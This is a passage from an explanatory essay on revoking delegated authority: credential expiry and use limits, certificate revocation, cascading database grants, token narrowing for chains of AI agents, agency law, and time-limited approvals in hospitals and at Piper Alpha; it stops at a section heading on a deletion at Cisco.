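In the most striking comparison, unauthorized operations fall from 6,000 to 50, a 120-fold reduction. But the program uses up 50 operations in half a tick, so it has to renew its credential 120 times as often as it would if the credential lasted 60 ticks. A credential that expired after half a tick would also have allowed 50 unauthorized operations. At a constant speed of v operations per tick, a limit of n operations is equivalent to a lifetime of n/v ticks. Parakhin puts the overhead at 2% because one operation in 50 requires a renewal. But if each renewal takes a full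 tick, as he assumes, and the program has to wait for it, two-thirds of the program's time would be spent waiting.

The use limit has less of an advantage in the other scenarios. In the bank scenario, it did slightly worse than expiry, partly because the revocation came when the 120-tick credentials had only 20 ticks left. In the burst scenario, it beat expiry by a factor of 184, but the expiring credentials lasted 3,000 ticks in a 300-tick simulation, so none could expire. Periodic checks did even better than the use limit there, because a check happened to fall about two ticks after the revocation. Parakhin concludes that the ranking of the methods changes with the circumstances.

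The work is a preprint by a single author, Parakhin, who works at Okta, which sells login and permission services. It rests on an analogy with processors that keep private copies of shared memory. When one processor changes a value, the hardware must invalidate the others' copies, much as a revocation must reach every stored permission. Parakhin matches the four states of a standard hardware scheme to four states of a credential, but acknowledges the match is partial. Memory hardware gets its guarantees from physical connections between the chips, whereas permissions travel over networks that lose messages. Credentials also expire and run out of uses, unlike copies in that hardware scheme.

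### Time limits and use limits together

Parakhin recommends against credentials limited only by time for agents that perform more than about ten operations a second. For slow agents, a use limit alone is worse than a time limit alone, because an agent that makes two calls a day on a 50-use credential could keep using it for 25 days after a revocation.

A credential can carry both limits and stop working at whichever comes first. Then:

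most unauthorized acts = min(n, v × L)

Suppose a credential expires after 50 uses or one hour, whichever comes first. After a revocation, an agent making 100 calls a second gets at most 50 more calls, and an agent that calls every 12 hours gets at most one. At a rate of n/L, here 50 calls an hour, both limits are reached at the same time. The issuer doesn't have to know the agent's call rate in advance, which is useful because it can change suddenly, as in the burst scenario.

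Both limits treat all acts as equal, but fifty unauthorized reads of a price list may do no harm, while a single transfer of £40,000 to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. Parakhin notes that an attacker controlling an agent could choose the n most damaging operations available. A company can instead limit the amount it could lose, for instance by issuing a credential that allows payments totaling up to £40,000, however many there are.

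Such a budget has to allow for payments whose outcome is unknown because the bank did not answer in time. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends keeping a record of the request and treating its share of the limit as possibly spent until the service confirms what happened. Revoking the grant stops the program from trying again, but it doesn't cancel a request the bank already has. No limit can recover information either, so an agent that read 50 customer records before losing its authority still has their contents.

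### The cost of checking

Checking more often shortens the window but adds delay, part of which Santos-Grueiro measured. In tests on a desktop computer and on rented cloud machines, CommitGate added an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the median time for admission, the preliminary decision on a request. The full process, from that decision through the reservation to the finished change, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds.

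The smaller figure measures the delay added by the way CommitGate organizes its checks, not the full delay of checking authority, because Santos-Grueiro compared CommitGate with a simpler program that made the same checks on the same evidence. On the desktop, the simpler program had median times of about 5 milliseconds to decide, 26 to issue a reservation, and 29 to use the reservation and write the change. A service with no approval check would skip the first two steps, so checking probably added about 30 milliseconds per change in that setup. The cloud machines were all in one zone, and the tests did not cover long periods of heavy competition or failures of the approval service.

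A very short reservation lifetime can also make authorized work fail. In one test, 16 workers changed separate tickets through a single client program. The program was slow, and a median of 342 milliseconds passed between issuing a reservation and using it, so almost no reservation with a 100-millisecond lifetime succeeded. When each worker had its own program, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds and more than 95% succeeded. An issuer that sets a very short lifetime therefore needs to know how long honest users take to use a reservation.

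### When the authority service cannot be reached

If a system checks whether authority still holds before acting and gets no answer, it can refuse and block legitimate work, or go ahead on an approval that may be stale, which is what the check was meant to prevent.

Allowing requests when the authorization service is unreachable looks reasonable if outages are accidents. If the service is unreachable 1% of the time, at moments unrelated to any wrongdoing, the check still catches 99% of attempts to use revoked authority. But if the person who benefits from the stale decision can also cause the outage, they will block the check every time, and it will catch none of their attempts.

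With use limits and expiry, a program can keep working during an outage until its credential runs out, and then it must stop. This grace period lasts for n/v or the credential's remaining lifetime, whichever is shorter. The issuer sets its length in advance, and an attacker who blocks messages cannot extend it.

### Web certificates

Browser makers have faced this choice on a very large scale. When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate, which is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to that site's name. A certificate authority issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the name. If a thief steals the site's private key, the thief can impersonate the site for as long as browsers accept the certificate. The owner therefore asks the authority to revoke the certificate.

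Certificate authorities published revocation lists that browsers could download. Later they also ran an online service for checking one certificate at a time, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

1. The browser receives the site's certificate, which contains the address of the authority's status service.
2. The browser asks the service whether the certificate is still good.
3. The service returns a signed answer, typically valid for a few days.
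4. If no answer comes, the browser carries on as though the answer had been favorable.

Engineers call step 4 soft-fail and call refusing the connection hard-fail. *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), an ImperialViolet post by the Chrome engineer Adam Langley, explains why browsers chose soft-fail. Status services were sometimes unreachable for ordinary reasons. For example, hotel networks often required guests to log in on a secure page while blocking every other address, including the status service. Under hard-fail, anyone who disabled one authority's status service would also have cut off access to all the sites that depended on it.

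To use a stolen key, an attacker usually has to intercept the victim's traffic, and an attacker who can do that can generally also block the browser's request for the certificate's status. Under soft-fail, the browser then accepts the certificate anyway. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares this to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". An attacker who could not block the request might still attach a favorable answer obtained before the revocation, because those answers stayed valid for days. Successful checks took a median of about 300 milliseconds and an average of nearly a second, and each one revealed to the certificate authority which site the user was visiting.

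Soft-fail still made sense for signed programs sent by email. An attacker can send an email without controlling the recipient's network, so blocking the check takes an ability the attack doesn't otherwise require. The payment program's designers can ask whether anyone who would profit from using a withdrawn approval could also block the check. A supplier normally can't disable the approval service, but a dishonest administrator might be able to.

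Chrome stopped making most online checks and began sending its users a daily list of important revocations, though the list was far from complete. To keep a revocation from reaching a user, an attacker then had to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation, instead of only during the attack. Another proposal, Must-Staple, required the website to supply a recent status answer with its certificate and the browser to refuse the connection without one, but few browsers supported it. Scott Helme, who writes about web security, observes that site owners did not want their own availability to depend on a status service they didn't control.

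The online service was also expensive to run. Feisty Duck, a publisher of security books and newsletters, reports that Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, was answering about 12 billion status requests a day. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* gave privacy as the main reason for closing the service and scheduled the shutdown for 6 August 2025, but Let's Encrypt kept its revocation lists.

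#### The move to shorter lifetimes

The industry is now relying more on expiry. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, set out a schedule for reducing the longest permitted lifetime. Helme lists the steps, which depend on when the authority issues the certificate:

| Date of issue | Longest lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
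| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The limit in October 2026 is therefore 200 days, but many certificates already have shorter lifetimes. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, updated in July 2026, its default is 90 days, and it will reduce its maximum to 45 days by February 2028. It also offers certificates valid for 160 hours, a little over six days. As heise online's *Let's Encrypt* reports, these contain no address for checking revocation. A thief who steals the key on the first day can use the certificate for up to 160 hours.

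The schedule also shortens how long a second kind of cached decision can be used. A certificate authority that has checked who controls a domain name may reuse the result when it issues later certificates. Under the old rules it could reuse a result for 398 days, so a certificate could still be valid 796 days after the check. By March 2029 the reuse period will be 10 days and the total will be 57.

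Short certificate lifetimes make outages easier to handle than online checks do. Under hard-fail, a one-minute outage of the status service blocks every visitor who arrives in that minute. A site that renews its six-day certificate halfway through has about three days to retry a failed renewal before visitors are affected. But even a 160-hour lifetime would be far too long for the payment program, which would have kept Monday's approval until the following Sunday.

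### Reversibility and urgency

Liu and colleagues conclude that whether to allow or refuse during an outage depends on the application. A simple comparison can help a company decide. Let p be the chance that the authority has ended, H the loss if the act goes ahead without authority, and C the cost of delaying an act that does have authority. If the only aim is to keep the expected loss low, the program should go ahead without an answer when:

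p × H < (1 − p) × C

In the earlier illustration, 2% of approvals lapse each week, so p is about 0.29% for a day-old approval. If the company could never recover the £40,000, the program should wait unless the delay would cost more than about £116. If the company expected to recover 90% of the money, that threshold would fall to about £12. For an approval half a year old, p is about 41%, and the threshold with no recovery is about £28,000. A late payment to a supplier rarely costs that much, so the program should hold the payment and try again when the register is back.

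Urgency can justify allowing an act even when it cannot be undone. If a doctor opens a patient's record in an emergency, the breach of privacy may be permanent, but refusing access could lead to the patient's death. A hospital can reasonably allow emergency access during an outage, record who used it, and review each case afterward. Delaying a routine request for the same record by an hour does little harm, so the hospital can refuse it until the service returns.

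The general rate of withdrawal is a poor estimate of p if somebody may have caused the outage in order to use a withdrawn approval. In that case, p could be close to 1 for requests that arrive during the outage. A company that cannot rule this out should refuse large payments and other irreversible acts, or ask a person to confirm the approval by another route.

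## Authority that has been passed on

In the cases so far, whoever withdrew a grant knew who held it. When holders can authorize others, the person who made the original grant may not know how many people now rely on it.

Doe let Smith read confidential data and cannot disable the capability that Smith stored. Doe can destroy the data, but that would also cut off users whom Doe still trusts. Smith may also have given others copies of the capability without telling anyone. To find out who can now read the data, Doe would have to search every segment in the system for copies and then trace every path by which users could reach them. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that such a search would bypass the protection mechanisms. They explain that the difficulty arises because copying a capability amounts to authorizing someone, and a simple capability system neither controls that step separately nor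 provides for undoing it.

### Limits on copying and Redell's indirect object

Some designers restricted copying. A "copy bit" in the capability can stop Smith from storing it, which prevents him from passing it on. A depth counter can limit the length of the chain. The count rises by one at each step away from the original capability, and the processor halts any program that tries to go beyond, say, three. CTSS, the older MIT system, used a software version with a limit of two. Other systems could keep capabilities only in working memory, so that every copy vanished at shutdown. These restrictions make capabilities less useful, because programs work well together when one can pass another exactly the access it needs.

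David Redell proposed a remedy that leaves copying alone.

1. Doe creates an indirect object, a small record that points to the data.
2. Doe gives Smith a capability for the record instead of one for the data.
3. Whenever Smith reads the data, the hardware goes through the record to reach it. The same happens for anyone to whom Smith has given a copy.
4. Doe destroys the record, and every copy of Smith's capability stops working.

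Doe no longer has to find the copies. With a separate record for each person, Doe can cut off Smith without affecting Jones. But until Doe destroys Smith's record, Smith can pass copies to anyone, and Doe can't see who has them. If Smith has given a copy to a stranger, Doe can cut off the stranger only by cutting off Smith too, unless Smith created a further record for the stranger. Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that indirect objects help only slightly with controlling and auditing the spread of access.

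They preferred the combined design, in which an access control list governs the temporary tickets used at lower levels. Smith can then give a pointer to anyone, but the system checks the name of whoever uses it. Access therefore also depends on who may change the list. To learn whether the user O'Hara could ever reach a file, someone must check whether O'Hara is on the list, may edit the list, may change who edits it, and so on.

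### Grants that depend on other grants

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes how permissions worked in System R, an IBM database. The creator of a table held every permission on it and could grant them to others. The creator could also add a "grant option", which let the recipient pass a permission on. The system recorded the giver, recipient and time of each grant, so it could find everyone affected by a revocation, but deciding whose access should end was harder.

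Their rule is that a revocation should leave permissions as they would be if the revoked grant had never occurred. If G₁ to Gₙ are the grants in order and someone revokes Gᵢ, then:

state(G₁, …, Gₙ, revoke Gᵢ) = state(G₁, …, Gᵢ₋₁, Gᵢ₊₁, …, Gₙ)

Suppose A created a table and has already given C permission to read it, with the grant option. Three more grants follow:

| Time | Giver | Recipient | May the recipient pass it on? |
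|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | B | Yes |
| 15 | B | D | No |
| 20 | C | B | Yes |

At time 30, A revokes the grant to B. Applying the rule means replaying the history without the first row. At time 15, B has no authority to pass on, so the grant to D fails. At time 20, C's grant to B succeeds, so B keeps access. D loses access, even though B could restore it a moment later with a new grant.

System R reaches this result without replaying anything. It finds the earliest grantable permission that B still has, which dates from time 20, and revokes whatever B granted before then. It repeats this for each person who loses a grant.

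The times matter because grants can form a circle. Suppose A authorizes X, X authorizes Y, and Y then authorizes X. If A revokes its grant and the system checks only whether X still has a grant from somebody, it finds the one from Y, whose own authority comes from X. X and Y could keep each other authorized indefinitely. The times reveal the circle because X authorized Y before receiving anything from Y. Lecture slides from Purdue University describe variants that ignore times to avoid long cascades. Under these, D would keep access because B still has permission from C. Such a system needs another way to detect circles, for example by tracing each chain of grants back to the table's creator.

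Fagin (1978), in *On an Authorization Mechanism*, found that System R could break its own rule by denying a permission that a user should have. The system kept at most one grant of each kind between the same two people and ignored later duplicates. In one example, B receives a permission from A and grants it to D at time 15. C then gives B the same permission, with the right to pass it on, and B grants it to D again at time 25. The system discards this second grant to D as a duplicate. When A revokes the grant to B, the system deletes the entry from time 15 and D loses access. Replaying the history without A's grant would leave D authorized, because B could still pass on C's permission at time 25. Fagin's correction keeps every grant, and he proved that the modified mechanism works correctly.

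Even with a correct version, A cannot predict whether revoking B's permission will end D's access, because A cannot see what other permissions B has. If C had authorized B at time 12 instead of 20, D would have kept access after A's revocation. A loses real control in this case if A gave B the permission only so that B could relay it to D. Griffiths and Wade therefore let users label a grant. If A's grant to B and B's grant to D have the same label, revoking the first removes the second, even if B has unlabeled permissions from C. This reproduces a feature of Redell's scheme, in which each copy descends from one particular capability.

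System R also cached decisions. It checked a user's permission for a table once per transaction (a group of commands that the database treats as a unit), and a revocation after that check had no effect until the transaction ended. D could therefore keep reading until then, even after the system had determined that D's access should end. Griffiths and Wade's reason for checking only once was that people use tables often and revoke permissions rarely.

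### Whether a grant should survive its giver

D has done nothing wrong in this example, and B was entitled to authorize D at time 15, so one can reasonably ask why a later decision about B should end D's access.

One answer is that B could lend D only what B had, and B had it only for as long as A allowed. Revocation would also be easy to defeat if D's access survived, since an employee who expected to lose access on Friday could authorize an accomplice on Thursday. The rule of Griffiths and Wade is especially suitable when A's grant to B was a mistake from the start, because everything that came from that grant should then be removed.

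Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, use the example of a promotion to argue that revoking someone's permissions should not always revoke the permissions they granted to others. An employee moves to a new job, and the company withdraws the permissions that went with the old one. The promotion gives no reason to doubt the employee's earlier grants, but under the System R rule, the colleagues who received them, and anyone those colleagues authorized in turn, lose their access unless another grant supports it. Someone then has to reissue these permissions, and application programs that depended on them stop working.

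The two cases differ in whose authority the giver was using. When the finance manager gives a clerk access to supplier accounts as part of her job, she exercises the company's authority through an office. The office continues after she leaves, and her successor can review the clerk's access. When she lets an assistant read her private notes, the assistant's authority derives from her personal permission, and it should normally end when hers does. (Agency law, which governs people who act for others, has its own rules about when authority ends.)

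Permissions attached to roles suit the first kind of authority. Bertino and colleagues (2001) explain that when someone changes jobs, an administrator only has to change which roles that person may use. The old role keeps its permissions for the next holder. A company could likewise record that the clerk's access came from the office of finance manager, as long as it also recorded who was using the office at the time. Otherwise, as with a shared login, no one could tell successive managers apart.

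The distinction does not settle every case. As with the manager's payment approvals, the company may want to keep the grants she made if she retired but suspend them for review if it dismissed her for collusion, and a bare revocation command doesn't include the reason.

Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia want databases to offer separate commands for the cascading revocation of System R and a noncascading revocation, which keeps the grants that the revoked user made and transfers them to the person who revokes. If A uses the noncascading command against B in the example, the system rewrites B's grant to D as though A had made it at time 15. D keeps access, and A can withdraw it later.

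In Bertino and colleagues' model, only the giver of a permission can revoke it. If D's grant were left in place after B lost all authority over the table, nobody would be entitled to revoke it. Transferring the grant to A avoids this problem, but A then appears as the giver of a permission that A may never have known about. They suggest notifying A or keeping a log of who originally made the grant.

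They also describe negative authorizations, which suspend a user's permissions without deleting them. This might suit an employee under investigation. Until someone lifts the block, the employee can't use the permissions, grant them to anyone else, or revoke earlier grants. People who received those earlier grants keep their access. To suspend them too, an administrator has to block each person separately.

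Somebody must also be able to act when the giver is absent, as Saltzer's locksmith could. Where access control lists form a tree, a superior can change any list below, but nothing checks how the superior uses that power. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss adding a "prescript", a rule that the system applies whenever someone tries to change a list. It might log the change, delay it for a day, or require a second person to request the same change. A one-day delay is a sensible precaution before adding a name, but delaying removals too would add a day to the staleness window, so a designer should probably set separate rules for adding and removing names.

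### Delegation between programs

Programs now pass authority to one another in much the same way. A company's purchasing assistant might hold a token that lets it read invoices and pay suppliers on the finance manager's behalf. If it needs another program to convert the amounts on some foreign invoices, it should not give that program its own token, which would also allow payments.

One solution is token exchange, which RFC 8693 standardizes for OAuth.

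1. The assistant sends its token to the issuer and asks for one that allows only reading invoices.
2. The issuer checks the assistant's token and its own rules, and then creates the narrower token. The new token can name both the manager and the program acting for her.
3. The assistant gives the new token to the conversion program, which presents it to the invoice service.

The issuer takes part in every exchange, so it can refuse if the manager has already withdrawn her permission. It can also record which token came from which, much as System R recorded grants, and later revoke a token along with every token derived from it. Under RFC 8693, an exchange is a single event that creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, and each deployment decides whether revoking the old token also revokes the new one.

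Exchanging a token for one from a different issuer can lengthen the staleness window. Suppose the company issues a one-hour token at 10:00 and the manager revokes it at 10:05. At 10:59, a program presents the token to a supplier's issuer, which checks only the signature and expiry time and replaces it with its own one-hour token. The new token works until 11:59, almost two hours after the revocation. With k issuers in a row and a lifetime of L at each, the window can approach k × L. If no token may outlast the one it replaces, the limit is L again.

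#### Narrowing a token without the issuer

Parakhin contrasts token exchange with macaroons and Biscuit tokens, which a holder can narrow offline. Macaroons, which Google researchers and their colleagues described in 2014, use a function called HMAC. It combines a secret key with a text to produce a short code. Someone who has the code and the text cannot work back to the key. If k is the issuer's secret key, the codes form a chain:

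- s₀ = HMAC(k, the token's identifier)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "invoices and payments only")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "reading only")

The assistant holds the first restriction and the code s₁. To narrow the token, it adds the second restriction, computes s₂, and gives the conversion program the whole text and s₂, but not s₁. The program can add further restrictions, but it can't remove "reading only" without s₁. The invoice service, which shares k with the issuer, recomputes the chain and accepts the token if the final codes match and the request meets every restriction.

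Biscuit tokens achieve a similar result with public-key signatures, so services can check them without holding a secret that could also create new tokens. In both designs, a narrowed token keeps all the earlier restrictions. If the original expires at 11:00, no token narrowed from it offline can last past 11:00, whereas an exchange between two issuers can extend the expiry time.

The issuer has no record of the narrower token. It can cancel the original by its identifier, and a service notified of the cancellation will refuse every token descended from it. But the manager may want to stop only the conversion program while the assistant keeps working. Someone who has seen the program's token must then identify it for the issuer. The issuer also may not know which services to notify, and a service that isn't notified will still find the chain of codes or signatures valid. Doe had the same problem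 with Smith's copies.

The assistant could also make the token work only while a certain entry remains in a register. The entry would serve as Redell's indirect object, and deleting it would disable the conversion program's token and any token derived from it. But the service would then have to check the register or receive its updates, which gives up some of the independence that made offline narrowing attractive.

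### Revocation across chains of agents

AI agents make long chains more likely because one agent can divide a task among others, which may divide it again. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, finds that existing OAuth methods work well when an agent uses several tools inside one organization while its user is present. They may not be enough when agents work across organizations or run for hours or days. The paper also warns that when agents start sub-agents, they create complicated chains of authorization with no clear way to narrow what each agent may do.

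Revoking an agent's access may be incomplete under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI models to tools. An agent logs in to an MCP server, which must then log in separately to the tool itself, such as a customer database. South notes that the second login often depends on custom code. An administrator who cuts off the agent at the first login may therefore leave the server's access to the database in place.

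South argues that when an organization retires an agent or suspects it has been compromised, it should delete the agent's identity across every connected system, not just revoke its current credentials. An experimental extension to SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across systems, would support this by treating agents as accounts. Deletion can remove the agent from systems that record it under that identity, but a sub-agent with its own identity and a token narrowed offline may not appear in the account records at all.

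Parakhin observes that much of the work on standards covers how to establish a chain of delegation, which he calls the easy half of the problem. In his model, revoking an agent that has delegated its authority starts a cascade that is complete only when every agent below it has confirmed the revocation. Unauthorized acts can continue until then, so a calculation that treats revocation as instantaneous underestimates the harm. The cascade also requires a list of the agents that must confirm, which offline narrowing does not produce.

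Even with a complete list, it is hard to notify every agent in a large tree. If an agent delegates to five others, each of those to five more, and each of those to another five, there are 155 agents below the first. If each notice independently has a 99% chance of arriving, the chance that all 155 arrive is about 21%. If agents relay the notices down the tree, one lost at the first level leaves 31 agents uninformed. Retrying helps, but short expiry times are still needed for the agents that no notice reaches.

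Parakhin says the OpenID Foundation's paper describes revocation across chains narrowed offline as "largely unsolved". South also uses the phrase for the wider goal of agents operating freely across the open web. In its March 2026 reply to questions from NIST, the US standards institute, the OpenID Foundation (2026) still described a gap between what users and agents expect and what developers have implemented. The July 2026 draft on security notices between companies would make a broken stream of notices easier to detect. But a company has to set up a stream before it can receive notices, so the draft doesn't help when a service accepts a narrowed token but has no stream set up with the issuer.

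## Approval records in organizations

Organizations passed authority down chains of people long before they passed it to programs. Many companies, hospitals and universities keep a register of delegated powers, often called a scheme of delegation, that lists who may commit the organization to what, and up to what limit. A university's register might include the entry "Head of Estates: building repairs up to £25,000". The head of estates signs a work order to repair a leaking roof and sends it to a contracts officer, who hires a builder because of her signature.

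The parts of this arrangement have counterparts in Multics:

| In Multics | In the university |
|---|---|
| Access control list | Register of delegated powers |
| Descriptor holding the result of an earlier check | Signed work order, or a ticket marked "approved" |
| Hardware that tests each reference | Contracts officer who hires the builder |
| Back-pointers from the list to the descriptors | A record of who holds copies of the order, if anyone keeps one |

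If the head of estates cancels the repair after copies of the order have gone out by email, she may not know who has one, so she cannot correct them all. The contracts officer therefore needs to check that the order still stands just before he hires the builder, because he is the last person who can stop the work at no cost. Organizations can easily leave nobody responsible for this check, because the officer assumes that the signature settled the matter and the head of estates assumes that he will ask before spending the money.

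### Where the comparison breaks down

A cell in an access matrix either contains a right or does not, but the words "building repairs" need interpretation. If the builder finds rotten beams and offers to replace half the roof for £25,000, somebody has to decide whether that is still a repair. Somebody also has to decide whether two £20,000 orders for the same roof stay within the limit.

Rules can also conflict. The university's finance rules may require three quotations for any job over £10,000, while its safety rules require the head of estates to fix a dangerous roof at once. Multics had a fixed order for its entries, but an organization may have no agreed order for its rules. The contracts officer then has to ask someone senior which rule to follow.

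Much authority is never written down. A porter who has bought light bulbs on the university's account for ten years may appear in no register, but hardly anyone would say he lacks permission. He also has authority under United States agency law, which covers agents, people who act for a principal and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets out this law in *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which courts often follow but do not have to. An agent has actual authority if, at the time of acting, the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act done. The porter meets this test because the university has paid for the bulbs for ten years.

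The legal test, like complete mediation, applies at the moment of action. But it depends on what the agent could reasonably believe, which no register can fully show.

### When an agent's authority ends

Under the Restatement, actual authority ends, even if no one withdraws it, when circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the building with the leaking roof burns down, the contracts officer no longer has authority to hire a roofer, although the order is still live and the register has not changed.

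Under the Restatement, a deliberate revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. Suppose the university's finance committee deletes the head of estates' entry from the register on Tuesday evening, and she signs an order on Wednesday morning before anyone tells her. In Multics, editing the list itself revoked access. Under the Restatement, she probably still had actual authority when she signed. She might not have had it if her job required her to consult the register before signing, because the Restatement defines notice to include facts that a person should know to fulfill a duty.

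A security engineer would consider Wednesday's order an unauthorized act within the staleness window, while a lawyer could well consider it authorized. The university has to pay the builder either way.

Under the previous Restatement of Agency, a principal's death generally ended an agent's authority at once, even if the agent had no way of knowing. Under the current one, the authority ends only when the agent has notice of the death, which protects people who act in good faith on an earlier approval.

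A borrower might give a lender the power to sell certain shares if the borrower fails to repay. The Restatement calls this a power given as security, and the borrower cannot ordinarily revoke it. But the power ends when the borrower repays the debt, so a buyer who sees only the signed document doesn't know whether the lender may sell.

### Apparent authority

The law also protects people who deal with an agent whose authority has ended. This is a serious objection to the view that an old approval is a weak reason to act.

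1. For three years, a university's buyer has ordered timber from the same merchant, and the university has paid every invoice.
2. On Monday, the university dismisses the buyer and tells him to place no more orders. His actual authority ends.
3. Nobody tells the merchant.
4. On Wednesday, the former buyer orders £15,000 of timber in the university's name, collects it and sells it.

The university will probably have to pay. Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes, because of the principal's own words or conduct, that someone may act for the principal. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains that actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief, while apparent authority depends on the outsider's. Under the Restatement, the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe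 that the agent has actual authority.

There is a good argument for this rule. The university knew about the dismissal immediately and could have warned its regular suppliers in one email. Without the rule, the merchant would have had to call the university before every sale, and nearly every call would have confirmed what he already believed. So one could argue that people should be able to rely on an old approval until whoever withdraws the authority tells them. Designers who send revocation notices to every copy of an approval also make the withdrawing party responsible for spreading the news.

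Whether authority existed and whether the merchant was justified in relying on it are separate questions. The buyer had no actual authority on Wednesday, but the merchant was justified in thinking that he did. Conversely, a merchant who ships timber to a stranger without asking any questions takes a foolish risk, even if the stranger turns out to be the university's new buyer. A court that makes the university pay decides who should bear the loss, without finding that Monday's dismissal had no effect.

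The merchant would not have been protected if he had heard about the dismissal, because his belief would not have been reasonable. He would also not have been protected if the former buyer had forged a letter of appointment and the university had done nothing to support it, because his belief would not have come from the university's conduct. The former buyer gets no protection, since he knew that he had no authority. Because the rule protects only outsiders, a company whose own payment program acts on a withdrawn approval cannot recover the money by arguing that it was reasonable to rely on the approval.

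Under the Restatement's rule on estoppel, a principal can be liable even for a belief it did nothing to create, if it knows that others hold the belief and might act on it but does not take reasonable steps to correct them. The outsider must also have been justified in acting on the belief and have suffered a loss by it. A university that discovers its former buyer is still placing orders should therefore contact the suppliers at once. The buyer's actual authority ended when the university told him, but notifying the suppliers is the only reliable way to end his apparent authority.

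### Approvals with a limited life

Some rules require people to check an approval again after a fixed time. In the United States, hospitals that treat Medicare patients must follow federal rules on restraining patients or shutting them in a room alone. The Federal Register (2006) published a version of these rules that prohibits standing orders and "as needed" orders, so a doctor cannot approve restraint in advance for whenever the staff think it necessary. For a violent or self-destructive patient, the main steps are:

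1. A physician, another licensed practitioner, or a specially trained nurse or physician assistant sees the patient within an hour of the start, as guidance from the State of Michigan sets out.
2. The order lasts at most four hours for an adult, two hours for a patient aged 9 to 17, and one hour for a younger child.
3. A practitioner may renew the order for the same period, up to a total of 24 hours.
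4. After 24 hours, a physician or other licensed practitioner must see and assess the patient before writing a new order.

State law can set stricter limits. In step 3, the practitioner talks to the nurse overseeing the patient's care and then decides whether to visit again. About 23 hours can therefore pass between the two examinations that the federal rule requires, and in that time the renewals may depend on what the nurse reports.

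The time limit is only a maximum. Staff must monitor the patient and end the restraint as soon as the danger has passed, even if the order has three hours left.

Article 7(3) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, and requires organizations to make withdrawing as easy as consenting. Withdrawal does not make earlier uses unlawful. Article 7 also requires organizations to be able to prove that a person consented. The regulation sets no expiry date for consent.

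Suppose a shop exports a mailing list on Monday, a customer withdraws consent on Tuesday, and the shop's contractor sends advertisements to the exported list on Wednesday. The shop can prove that the customer once consented, but it needs another legal ground for Wednesday's message. Emails it sent before the withdrawal remain lawful. Since exported lists don't expire, the shop must either correct every one of them or check for withdrawals before each mailing.

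Oil, gas and chemical plants commonly use a permit to work, a form that authorizes a particular job on particular equipment, usually for a limited time, and lists the precautions. *Guidance on permit-to-work systems*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, covers what to do when a crew suspends a job, hands it to another shift or returns the equipment to its operators. Following the guidance is voluntary, but an employer who does so will normally satisfy the law. When a job runs past the end of a shift, a typical permit form requires signatures confirming that the equipment is still safe to work on and that the new crew knows the hazards. The form then gets a new expiry time.

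| Approval | Who checks again | When | What they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint of a violent patient | Ward staff | Throughout | Whether the danger has passed |
| | Practitioner | At each expiry, and in person after 24 hours | Whether the patient still needs restraint |
| Consent to use personal data | The organization using the data | Before each use, unless withdrawals reach every copy | Whether the person has withdrawn consent |
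| Work permit | The people handing over and taking over the job | At the change of shift | The state of the equipment, and what the new crew knows |

The hospital and permit rules require someone to look at the patient or the equipment. A supervisor who signs a permit again without visiting the site extends it but gains no new information. The first principle in HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* is that issuing a permit does not, by itself, make a job safe.

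### Piper Alpha

Late on 6 July 1988, explosions and a fire destroyed most of Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 men (Macleod and Richardson, 2018). A week later, the British government set up a public inquiry under the judge Lord Cullen. The government published his report in November 1990 (Hansard, 1990).

The first explosion followed the restart of a pump:

1. Pump A was out of service for repair under one permit. A second permit covered work on its pressure safety valve. The crew had removed the valve and closed the opening with a metal disc.
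2. The crew did not finish the valve before the day shift ended.
3. That evening pump B, which had been doing the work, failed. The operators needed pump A to keep up production.
4. The control room staff knew about the repair to the pump but not about the missing valve. They returned pump A to service.
5. Gas leaked around the disc and ignited.

According to The Press and Journal, Lord Cullen found that failings in the shift handover and the permit system had left the operators unaware that the valve was missing.

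The Piper Alpha disaster shows the danger of acting without checking current status. The operators wanted to start the pump and needed to know the current state of the equipment, but they did not learn it. The permits authorized maintenance, not starting the pump, so this was not a case of someone acting on a revoked approval.

Reading the permit for the pump would not have been enough, because the two permits did not refer to each other. An operator would have had to look for every permit that affected the pump, and the crews had probably filed the two in different places. HSE's guidance now has a section on how permits interact. The records were also unreliable. Permits often lacked signatures or gas test results, and operations staff often did not inspect the site before suspending a permit at the end of a shift. According to the Oil & Gas Journal (1990), Lord Cullen also criticized the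 platform's operator, Occidental, for not providing the training that an effective permit system needed.

The valve permit was a reason not to start the pump, but the operators could start the pump without seeing it. A padlock on the pump's power supply, with the key held by the valve crew, might have forced the operators to ask the crew first. The pump would then have stayed off until they had the missing information, consistent with the principle of fail-safe defaults.

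### The deletion at Cisco

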